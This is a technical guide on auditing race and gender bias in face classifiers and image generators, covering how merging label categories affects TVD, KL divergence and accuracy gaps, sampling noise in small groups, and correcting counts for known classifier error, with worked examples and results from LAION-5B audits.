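But the labels can still reinforce ideas about how men and women should look. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about gender labels assigned to generated faces by either a classifier or a person. Suppose a developer adjusts a generator until a classifier labels half of the generated engineers female. The easiest way to reach that target may be to give the women long hair and heavy makeup, because the classifier most reliably recognizes those faces as female. The audit would show an equal split even though the images had become more stereotyped. The paper adds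 that gender bias can appear in an image's objects, background and composition, which a face label doesn't capture. An auditor can check for these problems by recording hair, makeup, clothing and setting separately for the faces labeled male and female.

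## Calculate what the mapping does to the bias measures

After mapping the labels into common categories, an auditor calculates a few bias measures from the counts. The choice of mapping changes these measures even when the classifiers' original labels stay the same. If the auditor treats both sides of each comparison the same way, merging categories can lower the usual measures but never raise them. Many audits treat the two sides differently, most often by resetting the target shares whenever the number of categories changes. Merging categories can then raise the bias score or change which of two classifiers gives the higher score.

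### Three measures

A representation audit compares the share $p_i$ of faces in each group with a reference share $r_i$. The total variation distance (TVD) adds up the differences and halves the sum:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p, r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - r_i|$$

This measure runs from 0 to 1 and equals the smallest share of faces that would have to change groups for the group shares to match the reference. Total surpluses always equal total shortfalls, so adding up the surpluses alone gives the same number.

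Some papers, such as *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), leave out the factor of one half, which doubles their scores. Others report a similarity instead. *DSAP* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) compares datasets with the Renkonen index from ecology, which equals one minus the TVD. An auditor should check the formula before comparing published scores.

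The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios of shares instead of differences:

$$D(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions match and has no upper limit. Swapping $p$ and $r$ gives a different number, so an auditor has to state which comes first.

For performance audits, a common measure is the largest gap, the difference between the best and worst group accuracies $a_i$:

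$$G = \max_i a_i - \min_i a_i$$

### Why merging can't raise them

Suppose an auditor merges groups 1 and 2 and adds up their reference shares in the same way. The TVD can't rise because

$$|(p_1 + p_2) - (r_1 + r_2)| \le |p_1 - r_1| + |p_2 - r_2|.$$

If both groups are overrepresented, or both underrepresented, the two sides are equal and the score stays the same. If one is overrepresented and the other underrepresented, the surplus and shortfall partly cancel and the score falls. Larger mergers are a series of these two-group mergers.

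For KL divergence, write each share as the share of its merged group $g$ times the share within that group. The logarithm then splits into two parts:

$$D(p \,\|\, r) = D(\tilde{p} \,\|\, \tilde{r}) + \sum_g \tilde{p}_g \, D(p^{(g)} \,\|\, r^{(g)})$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ and $\tilde{r}$ are the merged shares, and $p^{(g)}$ and $r^{(g)}$ are the shares within group $g$. The sum on the right is the part of the score that merging removes. It can't be negative, because $\ln x \le x - 1$ implies that no KL divergence is below zero. Merging therefore lowers the score unless, within each group, every category was over- or underrepresented by the same ratio.

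The largest gap needs even less. The accuracy of the merged group is

$$a_{12} = \frac{n_1 a_1 + n_2 a_2}{n_1 + n_2},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of test faces. This lies between $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the merger can't create a new best or a new worst. A simple average would also lie between them, but only the average by group size equals the share of correct answers in the merged group.

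Segregation researchers rely on the same property. Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte (2025), in *From First Principles to Multi-scale Decomposition*, argue that merging some identities should not increase a measure of how far a neighborhood differs from the whole population. They use a split like the one above to calculate how much of that difference each broad ethnic group hides.

The rule also covers soft mappings. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that passing both distributions through the same table of proportions can't increase KL divergence, and the argument for TVD is similar. Auditors can easily miss that both distributions must go through the table. If they soft-map a classifier's counts but compare them with unmapped census shares, the rule doesn't apply.

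Some popular measures don't follow the rule. Suppose three groups have 90 percent accuracy and a fourth has 70 percent. The sample standard deviation is 10 percentage points. If the auditor merges the three groups with equal accuracy, leaving 90 and 70 percent, the standard deviation rises to about 14 points, even though the model's answers haven't changed. The standard deviation counts each group once regardless of size, so merging the three high-accuracy groups gives the low-accuracy group more weight.

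### A worked audit

In this invented audit, two classifiers label the same 1,000 generated faces. Classifier A has seven race labels and classifier B has six.

| Label | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| White | 520 | 540 |
| Black | 90 | 80 |
| Latino | 80 | 70 |
| Asian | 110 (70 East Asian, 40 Southeast Asian) | 180 |
| Indian | 60 | 50 |
| Middle Eastern | 140 | 80 |

The auditor wants to know how far the collection is from equal representation. With seven groups, an equal share is one seventh, or 14.3 percent. White is the only group above that share in A's counts, so A's TVD is 0.520 − 0.143 = 0.377.

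To compare A with B, the auditor merges A's two Asian labels, which leaves six groups and makes the equal share one sixth. The auditor might then combine Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern into Other, leaving four groups, or reduce everything to White and non-White. The table shows the TVD at each stage against two references. One uses equal shares recomputed for each new set of groups, and the other adds up the original sevenths as the groups merge.

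| Groups | A, recomputed | B, recomputed | A, carried through | B, carried through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 0.377 | n/a | 0.377 | n/a |
| Six | 0.353 | 0.387 | 0.377 | 0.397 |
| Four | 0.300 | 0.290 | 0.377 | 0.397 |
| Two | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.377 | 0.397 |

When the shares are recomputed, B's labels show more bias than A's with six groups, slightly less with four, and more with two. The two-group scores also make the collection look almost perfectly balanced, although A and B both label more than half of the faces White.

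The cause is the target for Other. In the seven-group scheme, the target for Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern people together is three sevenths of the faces, or 43 percent. When the auditor resets it to one quarter, A's 28 percent goes from a large shortfall to a small surplus. A's score is then 0.27 for White plus 0.03 for Other. B has only 20 percent in Other, still below the target, so its score is just its White surplus of 0.29.

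KL divergence gives the same reversals. With the observed shares as the first argument and the reference recomputed for each scheme, A and B score 0.346 and 0.410 with six groups, 0.230 and 0.221 with four, and 0.001 and 0.003 with two. These scores follow from van Erven and Harremoës's formula, in which the divergence from equal shares is $\ln K$ minus the entropy of the observed shares. Here $K$ is the number of groups and entropy measures how evenly the faces are spread across them, so every change of scheme changes the reference as well as the counts.

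Dividing each score by the largest value possible with that number of groups doesn't help. A and B have the same number of groups in each row, so the auditor would divide both scores by the same number, which doesn't change the ranking. The Shannon evenness index, which Dominguez-Catena and colleagues describe as a measure of balance that doesn't depend on the number of groups, divides the entropy by $\ln K$. A's counts score higher on this index with six groups (0.81 against 0.77), B's score higher with four (0.841 against 0.834), and A's score higher with two.

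Carrying the original shares through the mapping leaves the TVD unchanged, because White is the only overrepresented group and it never merges with another. KL divergence falls slightly at each step, from 0.428 to 0.424, 0.406 and 0.394 for A, and from 0.440 to 0.436 and 0.432 for B. By the split formula, 0.018 of A's 0.022 drop between seven groups and four comes from merging three quite unequal categories into Other, and 0.004 comes from merging the two Asian categories.

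Carrying the shares through prevents a rise in TVD, but the ranking can still change. Suppose the auditor merges Middle Eastern with White instead, as the US census does, and gives the merged group two sevenths. A's TVD falls slightly, to 0.374, while B's falls to 0.334, so A's labels now show more bias than B's. B labeled too few faces Middle Eastern to fill their share, and merging lets that shortfall offset part of its White surplus. A labeled almost exactly the expected number Middle Eastern, so merging offsets very little.

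The sevenths are also somewhat arbitrary. They give Asian people two sevenths of the total only because FairFace's list, which A uses, has two Asian labels. Starting from B's list would give them one sixth. A reference based on a real population avoids this problem because a group's share doesn't depend on how many labels a list gives it. Wei and colleagues put White people at about 11 percent of the world's population. Against their four-group reference, A scores about 0.41 and B about 0.43, and the scores are the same with two groups. But population shares aren't always the right target either, so an auditor should choose the reference before merging any labels, and for reasons unrelated to the classifiers' lists.

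The four-group reversal depends on a difference of only 0.01, and A's two-group score of 0.020 is within sampling error of zero for 1,000 faces, so an auditor shouldn't make much of either. But the drop from 0.377 to 0.020 is far too big to be noise, and it comes entirely from the choice of groups and targets.

### Empty categories and KL divergence

Wei and colleagues calculate KL divergence with the world population first and the generated faces second. In that order, the score is infinite if a generator never draws some group, because the formula divides by that group's share of the generated faces. Merging the missing group with one that does appear makes the score finite, so a single merger can change the result drastically even though the merging rule still holds.

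Their results for two image generators show how unstable this makes the measure. Kolors generated 3 Black faces in 1,000 and SANA generated none. The two have nearly the same TVD for race, 0.74 for Kolors and 0.72 for SANA, but their KL divergences are 1.96 and 5.07. SANA's KL divergence is finite only if a small positive number replaced the zero, and its value then depends largely on that number.

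The uncertainty around Kolors' score has the same cause. The 95 percent interval for its TVD is narrow, from 0.72 to 0.76, while the interval for KL divergence runs from 1.74 to 5.54. Wei and colleagues computed these intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the generated faces. Only three of those faces were Black, so about one sample in twenty would contain none, and the KL divergence would jump. An auditor who has rare categories should treat TVD as the main measure, or put the observed shares first when calculating KL divergence.

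### What breaks the rule

Recomputing equal shares can raise a score as well as lower it. A dataset with one seventh of its faces in each of the seven FairFace groups has a TVD of zero. Under a White and non-White scheme with a target of half each, the same dataset scores 0.357, because White people make up one seventh of it. It then looks about as biased as the collection in the worked audit did with seven groups.

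Merging only one side of the comparison has a similar effect. If the auditor relabels A's Middle Eastern faces as White but leaves the reference at one seventh for each group, A's White share rises to 66 percent against a target of 14.3 percent, and its TVD rises from 0.377 to 0.517. This can happen by accident when the classifier and the census use the same category names but define them differently.

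The rule applies to merging categories, not dropping them, even when the auditor drops the same categories from the reference. Suppose the auditor removes Latino and Middle Eastern faces and compares the remaining White, Black, Asian and Indian faces. This removes 220 faces from A and 150 from B. The White share becomes 520 / 780, or 66.7 percent, for A and 540 / 850, or 63.5 percent, for B. The carried-through reference for White is one fifth, since White people make up one of the five remaining sevenths. The scores rise to 0.467 for A and 0.435 for B.

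| Treatment of Latino and Middle Eastern | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate categories | 0.377 | 0.397 |
| Merged with Indian as Other | 0.377 | 0.397 |
| Dropped | 0.467 | 0.435 |

Both scores went up and the ranking reversed, even though the reference changed to match. A's labels look worse mainly because A put more faces into the categories that the auditor dropped. An auditor who drops a category should therefore also publish the score with that category included, at least for the classifiers that have it.

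For performance audits, the rule depends on the merged accuracy being an average of the original accuracies. This holds when race is used only to group the test faces, as in an audit of a smile detector, but not when the model's task is to label race, because merging then changes which answers count as correct. In Kärkkäinen and Joo's tests, for example, FairFace was more accurate on the merged Asian group than on East Asian or Southeast Asian faces separately, because confusing the two no longer counted as an error.

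Merging categories can widen the largest accuracy gap between groups. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 70 percent of the faces in each of three groups, White, East Asian and Southeast Asian, and its only mistakes on Asian faces are swapping the two Asian labels. The gap is zero before the merger. After the two Asian categories are merged, the classifier labels every Asian face correctly but still only 70 percent of White faces, so the gap is 30 percentage points.

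Merging categories can also change false match rates in face verification. A test of false matches compares photographs of different people, often within one group. If an auditor merges East Asian and Southeast Asian and draws new pairs from the combined group, some pairs will have one person from each. Those pairs may be easier to tell apart, which would bring the false match rate below the average of the two original rates. The auditor can avoid this by keeping the original pairs and adding up their errors.

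### A gap between two named groups can move either way

The rule for the largest gap covers the gap between the best and worst groups, whichever they are, but not the gap between two groups the auditor named in advance, such as White and Asian.

Suppose a face analysis model is right about 90 percent of White faces, 95 percent of East Asian faces and 80 percent of Southeast Asian faces. The result for Asian faces depends on the mix of the test set:

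| East Asian to Southeast Asian | Asian accuracy | Compared with White |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 0.9125 | 1.25 points higher |
| 2 to 1 | 0.9000 | Equal |
| 1 to 3 | 0.8375 | 6.25 points lower |

An auditor would conclude that the model works slightly better for Asian people with the first mix, and clearly worse with the last. The gap between White and East Asian faces was 5 points, so broadening "East Asian" to "Asian" can shrink or widen the reported gap. The largest gap was 15 points before the merger and is smaller for all three mixes, as the rule requires.

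None of the merged figures shows that the model fails on one in five Southeast Asian faces. The same problem can arise with other attributes, such as age. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lending system that treats people under 30 and people over 60 alike overall, while applicants aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than those aged 60 to 65.

If two audits report different gaps between White and Asian faces, an auditor should therefore first compare the mix of groups within "Asian". When both audits publish accuracy for the smaller groups, the auditor can reweight those figures to the same mix. For example, an even mix of the figures above gives an Asian accuracy of 87.5 percent, regardless of how many faces from each group were in the original test. This reweighting is impossible when the audits publish only the merged figure.

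### Five race categories or four

Wei and colleagues found that merging race categories changed how two classifiers compared. To check their choice of FairFace for auditing image generators, they compared it with DeepFace on 739 real portraits from the Chicago Face Database and on 40,000 generated faces. For the generated faces, they treated the race in the prompt as the correct label. They scored both classifiers with five race categories and again with four, after merging Indian and Latino. The table gives accuracy in percent.

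| Test faces | Categories | DeepFace | FairFace | FairFace's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | Five | 69.96 | 86.62 | 16.66 points |
| Real photographs | Four | 79.70 | 89.95 | 10.25 points |
| Generated faces | Five | 75.77 | 78.94 | 3.17 points |
| Generated faces | Four | 80.23 | 87.92 | 7.69 points |

FairFace leads in every row, but the same merger cut its lead by more than a third on photographs and more than doubled it on generated faces. With five categories, an auditor would conclude that the choice of classifier matters a lot for photographs and little for generated faces, but the two leads are much closer with four.

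Merging categories can only turn wrong labels into right ones, so each gain in accuracy is the share of faces whose labels changed from wrong to right. On photographs, DeepFace gained 9.7 points and FairFace 3.3. On generated faces, DeepFace gained 4.5 points and FairFace 9.0, or roughly 3,600 of the 40,000 faces. These must be mostly Indian faces labeled Latino and Latino faces labeled Indian. They may also include faces that a classifier labeled Middle Eastern, since the four-group scheme in the main audit puts Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern in Others.

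The five races appear to have had equal numbers of prompts, so about 16,000 of the generated faces would have been meant to be Indian or Latino. The 3,600 FairFace mistakes that disappear when the categories are merged would then affect more than a fifth of those faces. Some of these may be the generator's errors instead, because a generator can draw a face that doesn't match the race in the prompt. Merging the categories hides both kinds of error, so the four-category accuracy of 88 percent is weak evidence of how well FairFace would do in an audit that needs to count Indian or Latino people.

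Merging categories favors the classifier that confuses them with each other more often, because those mistakes no longer count. An auditor can't predict which classifier this will be from overall accuracy or from a test on a different kind of image. The practical remedy is to check each classifier's confusion matrix before deciding which categories to merge.

### Small groups exaggerate gaps

Keeping every category separate leaves fewer test faces in each group, so chance affects each group's accuracy more. Having more groups also makes it more likely that at least one group's accuracy will appear unusually high or low.

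Suppose a model is correct on 80 percent of the faces in every group, so the true gap is zero. An auditor tests it on 1,000 faces divided evenly among the groups. The table gives the average gap the auditor would measure between the best and worst groups, calculated with a normal approximation.

| Groups | Faces in each | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two (White, non-White) | 500 | 2 points |
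| Seven races | 143 | 9 points |
| Seven races by two genders | 71 | 16 points |

An audit with 14 groups would therefore typically report a 16-point gap for a model with no real gap between groups. Merging groups reduces this noise, which accounts for part of the fall in the measured gap, but the gap alone doesn't show how large that part is.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the problem affects all the usual summaries, including the largest gap, the ratio of best to worst, and the variance. In a simulation, they divided about 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. Every summary was too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model is less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands. Comparing a seven-label race scheme with a four-label one has the same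 flaw. Group size also matters, because a few groups of very uneven size can be noisier than many equal ones.

For the variance, they can calculate the excess exactly:

$$E[\text{measured variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group *k*'s accuracy, the typical size of its sampling error. An auditor can estimate it as $\sqrt{a_k(1 - a_k)/n_k}$, subtract the average of the squared standard errors from the measured variance, and replace any negative result with zero. In the seven-group row, each standard error is about 3.3 points, so the expected measured variance is about 0.0011. This variance comes entirely from sampling error, and the subtraction removes it on average.

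Putting an interval around the corrected figure takes a second correction. Bootstrapping resamples faces that already contain sampling error, so every resample has two layers of it. Lum and colleagues tested this with 100 groups and 5,000 people. When all groups truly had the same accuracy, the 95 percent intervals never contained the correct answer of zero variance, even after one round of correction. They then derived a double correction, which subtracts for each group in each resample

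$$\frac{2a(1-a)}{n} - \frac{a(1-a)}{n^2},$$

where $a$ is the group's accuracy in the resample. Its intervals contained the true variance at least 99 percent of the time when the groups were equal and 93 to 95 percent of the time when they weren't.

They also applied it to a model that predicts income from 1994 US census records. The model's true positive rate, the share of high earners it correctly identified, seemed to differ clearly among racial groups and among age groups. After the double correction, the intervals for these differences included zero. The smallest racial group made up 0.9 percent of the test data and the smallest age band 0.1 percent. The data therefore can't show whether the model treats the groups equally.

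The largest gap has no correction this simple, but an auditor can shuffle the group labels among the test faces many times and measure the gap after each shuffle. If the real gap is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, noise alone could explain it. Where a dataset has several photographs of each person, each shuffle should give all of a person's photographs the same label, because they aren't independent.

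A group below a certain size can't provide evidence of a disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) finds this limit by calculating how many bad outcomes a group of a given size must have before a test can rule out chance. For example, with an overall error rate of 10 percent and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, a group of 40 faces needs at least 8 errors, double the overall rate. A group of 5 needs at least 3. A single face can't be enough, because one error would happen by chance 10 percent of the time.

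### Groups for training and groups for testing

Some auditors also help fix the models they test, and the best groups for measuring a gap may not be the best for reducing it. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) trained models to predict people's income and travel time from US Census Bureau survey data for California. They used an ordinary neural network and five methods designed to make predictions fairer across groups.

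The researchers gave the models data on the same people, with Asian and Pacific Islander identity recorded at three levels of detail. The broadest level put all of these people in one group, the middle level separated Asian from Pacific Islander people, and the finest level had more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian, each with at least 300 people. Whichever level a model used, they measured the largest gap in true positive rate among the finest groups, so a model could not score better just because its categories combined groups with different rates.

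No level of detail in the training groups was best for every method and dataset. The models trained on the finest groups often did not do best, even though the test used the same labels. For travel time, one of the fairness methods trained with two groups had the smallest gap, 0.03. The researchers suggest that a model may fit the quirks of very small groups, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from shared training data.

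They found the same for people whose recorded race was Other. They tried keeping these people as a separate group, reassigning each to the race of the most similar person in the data, and leaving the category out of training. Keeping the group separate usually worked best for predicting employment, but two of the methods did better with reassignment when predicting income.

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that changing the groups used in training raised the worst group's accuracy by up to 0.21 and shrank the accuracy gap by up to a factor of ten. Some groupings gave worse results than no intervention.

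The census experiments used tables of facts about people instead of images, and race labels from a survey instead of a classifier, so they don't show which level of detail would work best for training a vision model. An auditor who compares models trained on different category schemes should still copy the experiments' design by testing all the models on one fixed set of groups, as detailed as the data allow.

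Wang and colleagues recommend showing error bars for small groups and adding results for the larger group that contains them. In the worked audit, classifier A labeled 40 faces Southeast Asian. If a model is right about 80 percent of them, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. For all 110 Asian faces at the same accuracy, it is about 7 points. Publishing both results lets readers see a possible problem for Southeast Asian people and how uncertain it is.

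## Separate the effect of the mapping from classifier error

Two classifiers can still give different counts after an auditor maps their labels into common categories. The mapping may have matched categories that cover different people, or at least one of the classifiers may be mislabeling faces. The auditor needs to know which, because a better mapping won't help if a classifier labels women as men.

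### Disagreements in the LAION-5B audit

The LAION-5B audit by Dominguez-Catena and colleagues is useful here because they ran FairFace and DeepFace on the same 79,902 faces. They drew about a million image links, could download 464,161 images, and discarded faces smaller than 48 by 48 pixels. A little under half of the remaining faces came from the English part of the collection and the rest from the multilingual part. They merged FairFace's two Asian labels to match DeepFace's single one and left the other race and gender labels unchanged.

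White people were the largest group in every classifier's results, at 50 to 60 percent, and men outnumbered women. Several other results differed between classifiers.

| Result | FairFace | DeepFace | Could the mapping explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male share | 57 to 61% | More than 70% | No |
| Asian faces | Fewer | More | Perhaps a small part |
| Middle Eastern faces | More | Fewer | Perhaps a small part |
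| Black women, compared with the number expected | Slightly too many | Too few | No |

Sampling error can't explain these differences either, because both classifiers labeled the same faces.

Both classifiers use the same two gender labels, so mapping didn't cause the gap between their male shares. The gap is more than 9 points, which is too large for their published error rates to explain. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues cite gender accuracy of 94 percent for FairFace and 97.4 percent for DeepFace, each on a different test set. If those figures held for LAION-5B, FairFace's male share could be off by at most 6 points and DeepFace's by at most 2.6, so the two could differ by at most 8.6 points. At least one classifier was therefore less accurate on these faces than its published figure.

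The mapping might affect the results for Asian and Middle Eastern faces in one way, because FairFace has two Asian labels and DeepFace has only one. If FairFace scores a face 0.35 for Middle Eastern, 0.30 for East Asian and 0.28 for Southeast Asian, it returns Middle Eastern, even though the Asian scores add up to 0.58. Merging the two Asian labels afterward doesn't change that result. This would give FairFace fewer Asian and more Middle Eastern faces than DeepFace, which is the pattern in the audit. But few faces probably score so evenly across those three labels, so most of the difference is likely classifier error. An auditor can check by adding the two Asian scores before choosing the top label.

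The main weakness of the race classifier that Girrbach and colleagues built for LAION-400M is that it confuses East Asian and Southeast Asian faces. That confusion can't cause the remaining disagreements in the LAION-5B comparison, because merging the two categories removed it. In those disagreements, one classifier labeled a face Asian and the other gave it a non-Asian label.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared the number of Black women with the number expected if race and gender were unrelated, so a classifier that mislabels the same fraction of women in every racial group can't reverse their result. Suppose women make up 42 percent of the Black people in a collection and 40 percent of everyone. If a classifier labels a quarter of all women as men, the measured shares fall to 31.5 and 30 percent, and Black women are still slightly overrepresented. If it mislabels 40 percent of Black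 women but still a quarter of other women, the measured share of women among Black people falls to about 25 percent, and Black women appear underrepresented. So either at least one classifier's gender errors depended on race, or the two classifiers labeled different people Black.

### DeepFace labels many women as men

Tests on other images suggest that DeepFace is the main source of the gender disagreement. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), Doh, Gulati and colleagues generated 26,400 faces with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each prompt named a race and a gender, and most added a trait such as "happy" or "unintelligent". They cropped the pictures to the face and treated the gender in the prompt as correct. The table shows the percentage of faces from the older version, 2.1, that each classifier labeled correctly when the prompt included no trait.

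| Faces | FairFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 100 | 61 |
| White women | 95 | 56 |
| Black women | 95.5 | 32.5 |
| Men of all three races | 98.9 | 99.6 |

DeepFace did worst on Black women, which would produce the reversal in the LAION-5B audit. It did better on faces from the newer version, 3.5, but labeled only 76.5 percent of the women correctly, compared with 100 percent of the men.

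An image generator may not produce the gender specified in the prompt, so some of DeepFace's apparent errors could be reasonable labels for ambiguous images. This can't explain most of them, since FairFace labeled nearly all the same faces as women. Cropping out clothing and background may also have made the task harder than in an ordinary audit.

Other studies found smaller errors or errors in the same direction. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön measured 93 percent gender accuracy for DeepFace on their generated pictures, and over 99 percent for both FairFace and CLIP. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested DeepFace on photographs from the FairFace dataset and also found that it tended to label women as men. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier put men at about 55 percent of LAION-400M after dropping unclear cases, which is closer to FairFace's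 figure than to DeepFace's, although the collection is different.

### Correct a count for known errors

If an auditor knows how often a classifier mislabels each group, they can estimate the true shares from the observed ones. Let $m$ be the true male share. Let $r_m$ and $r_f$ be the recalls for men and women, meaning the fraction of each group that the classifier labels correctly. The faces labeled male are the men it got right and the women it got wrong, so the observed male share is

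$$q = m\,r_m + (1-m)(1-r_f).$$

Collecting the terms that contain $m$ gives $q = (1-r_f) + m(r_m + r_f - 1)$, and therefore

$$m = \frac{q - (1-r_f)}{r_m + r_f - 1}.$$

Suppose a classifier labels 70 percent of faces male, and its recalls are 0.98 for men and 0.80 for women. The corrected share of men is (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.78, or about 64 percent. It is lower because the classifier labeled a fifth of the women male, and they outnumbered the men it labeled female.

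The correction can also raise the larger share. If both recalls were 0.90, an observed 70 percent would become (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 75 percent. Equal error rates move both observed shares toward one half, because the classifier mislabels more faces from the larger group than from the smaller one.

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) tested this correction under the name CLEAM. Workers on Mechanical Turk labeled about 9,000 faces from each of two generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and roughly 2,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion were labeled in a similar way. The paper compares each classifier's count with the count from these human labels. The table shows three of its results for gender, in percent.

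| Generator and classifier | Recall for women | Recall for men | Women, counted by people | Women, counted by classifier | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, ResNet-18 | 94.7 | 98.3 | 64.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| StyleGAN2, VGG-16 | 80.1 | 91.9 | 64.2 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| Stable Diffusion, CLIP | 99.8 | 97.5 | 18.6 | 20.3 | 18.7 |

An auditor using VGG-16 would have reported that the generator was nearly balanced when almost two thirds of its faces were women. The CLIP result shows why high average accuracy isn't enough. CLIP mislabeled only 2.5 percent of men, but men were such a large majority that these mistakes raised the count of women by about 9 percent.

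Teo and colleagues measured the recalls on CelebA-HQ, a set of real celebrity portraits. StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin were trained to imitate the same portraits, so the classifiers probably made similar mistakes on the real and generated faces, which is close to the best case for the method. CLEAM's intervals allow only for chance variation in the classifier's counts and treat the recalls as exact, so they will be too narrow if the recalls come from a small test.

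They also compared CLEAM with an existing method, Black Box Shift Estimation, which reduced the errors less. That method assumes that the group shares differ between the test faces and the new faces, but that faces from the same group look alike in both sets. They suspect that this assumption is too strong. CLEAM relies on much the same assumption when it reuses recalls from real photographs, so its better results don't show that an auditor can ignore differences in how a group's faces look between the two sets.

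### Recalls from the wrong images

The LAION-5B audit shows how inaccurate a correction can be when the recalls come from other images. The table shows a DeepFace male share of 70 percent corrected with recalls from three different tests. The first row is based on the assumption that the published accuracy applies equally to men and women.

| Where the recalls come from | Men | Women | Corrected male share |
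|---|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy | 0.974 | 0.974 | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, no trait in the prompt | 1.000 | 0.765 | 61% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, no trait in the prompt | 0.996 | 0.511 | 42% |

The same count is compatible with either a large male majority or a female majority. The middle row's match with FairFace's higher figure isn't a reason to choose that row. None of these tests used web photographs like those in LAION-5B.

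The accuracy of race labels also varies between sets of images. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports that CLIP labeled race poorly in the paper's generated images, while Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön found CLIP 95 percent accurate in theirs.

The safest approach is to have people label some of the faces under audit. The auditor can avoid the division in the formula by sampling faces according to the label the classifier gave them. Suppose it labeled 70 percent of a collection male. People check 200 of those faces and find that 90 percent are men, then check 200 faces labeled female and find that 4 percent are men. The estimated male share is (0.70 × 0.90) + (0.30 × 0.04), or 64 percent, with a margin of error of about 3 points. With this method, the auditor doesn't have to assume that the faces resemble some other test set, but can't reuse the percentages for other collections because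 they depend on the mix of men and women in this one.

Quantification, a related field, develops methods for estimating group shares directly instead of labeling individuals and counting the labels. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, 2021) reports that these methods measured differences between groups better than earlier approaches in five kinds of experiment designed around common problems, such as data that change between training and use.

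### More than two categories

With several categories, the auditor uses the whole confusion matrix $C$. In matrix form, the observed shares are $q = C^{\mathsf T} p$. If the matrix has an inverse, the corrected shares are

$$\hat{p} = (C^{\mathsf T})^{-1} q.$$

Teo and colleagues give the same equation for three labels, though they tested only attributes with two labels. The equation becomes unreliable when two rows of the matrix are nearly the same, which makes the matrix nearly singular. The classifier then treats two groups almost alike, so its counts are little help in estimating how many people belong to each.

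In this invented example, a classifier often labels both Latino and Middle Eastern people White.

| Reference label | Labeled White | Labeled Latino | Labeled Middle Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Latino | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Middle Eastern | 40% | 25% | 35% |

If the true shares are 70 percent White, 20 percent Latino and 10 percent Middle Eastern, the classifier should label 75.0 percent of faces White, 13.7 percent Latino and 11.3 percent Middle Eastern. Applying the inverse of the matrix to those figures recovers the true shares exactly. But in a sample of 1,000 faces, the classifier could easily label 12.2 percent Latino and 12.8 percent Middle Eastern, and the corrected shares would be 5 percent Latino and 25 percent Middle Eastern. If it labeled 11.5 percent Latino, which is still within the normal margin of error, the corrected Latino share would be minus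 2 percent.

The 5 percent figure is as unreliable as the negative share, but the problem is harder to notice because 5 percent looks plausible. Software can force every share to be zero or more, but that hides the problem without supplying the missing information.

The combined share of Latino and Middle Eastern people stays at 30 percent in all these cases, so an auditor can get a stable answer by merging the two categories before correcting. This works well here because the classifier labels 40 percent of each group White. If it labeled 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other White, the merged group's recall would depend on how many people came from each, which the auditor doesn't know.

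Correction can also help test a mapping. The auditor has people label a sample using written definitions of the common categories, corrects each classifier's counts with that classifier's matrix, and compares the results. If the corrected counts match, the classifiers' different errors explain the original gap. If the counts still differ by more than the margin of error, at least one matrix is wrong or doesn't fit the images. When the auditor instead takes each matrix from that classifier's own test set, a remaining gap may also mean that the two test sets use different definitions of a category.

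### Bounds when the error rates are unknown

An auditor who can't measure the recalls can use a weaker assumption to find the range of possible true shares. If at most 10 percent of all labels are wrong, a reported male share of 70 percent means a true share between 60 and 80 percent. *Skip sequencing* (2008) credits the general form of this approach to the economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski, and describes a version that assumes a minimum recall for every group instead.

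Suppose both recalls are at least 0.80. The true male share is lowest if the classifier labels every man correctly and misses as many women as the assumption allows. It is highest if the reverse is true:

$$\frac{q - 0.20}{0.80} \le m \le \frac{q}{0.80}.$$

If a classifier labels 70 percent of people as men, the true share of men could be anywhere from 62.5 to 87.5 percent. If the auditor also knows that the recall for men is at least 0.98, the upper limit falls to about 71 percent. Evidence about one group's recall can narrow the range a lot even when the other group's recall remains uncertain.

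The same reasoning gives the error rate needed to overturn a finding. If LAION-5B were evenly split, FairFace would have to label at least 14 percent of women as men to produce its lowest male share, 57 percent. Doh and colleagues found that FairFace mislabeled a smaller share of women in every condition they tested, so a male majority in LAION-5B seems likely. DeepFace could produce its 70 percent from an even split if it labeled 40 percent of women as men. It mislabeled more than that on the older generator's faces, so its count alone is weak evidence of a male majority, even though its male share is higher than FairFace's.

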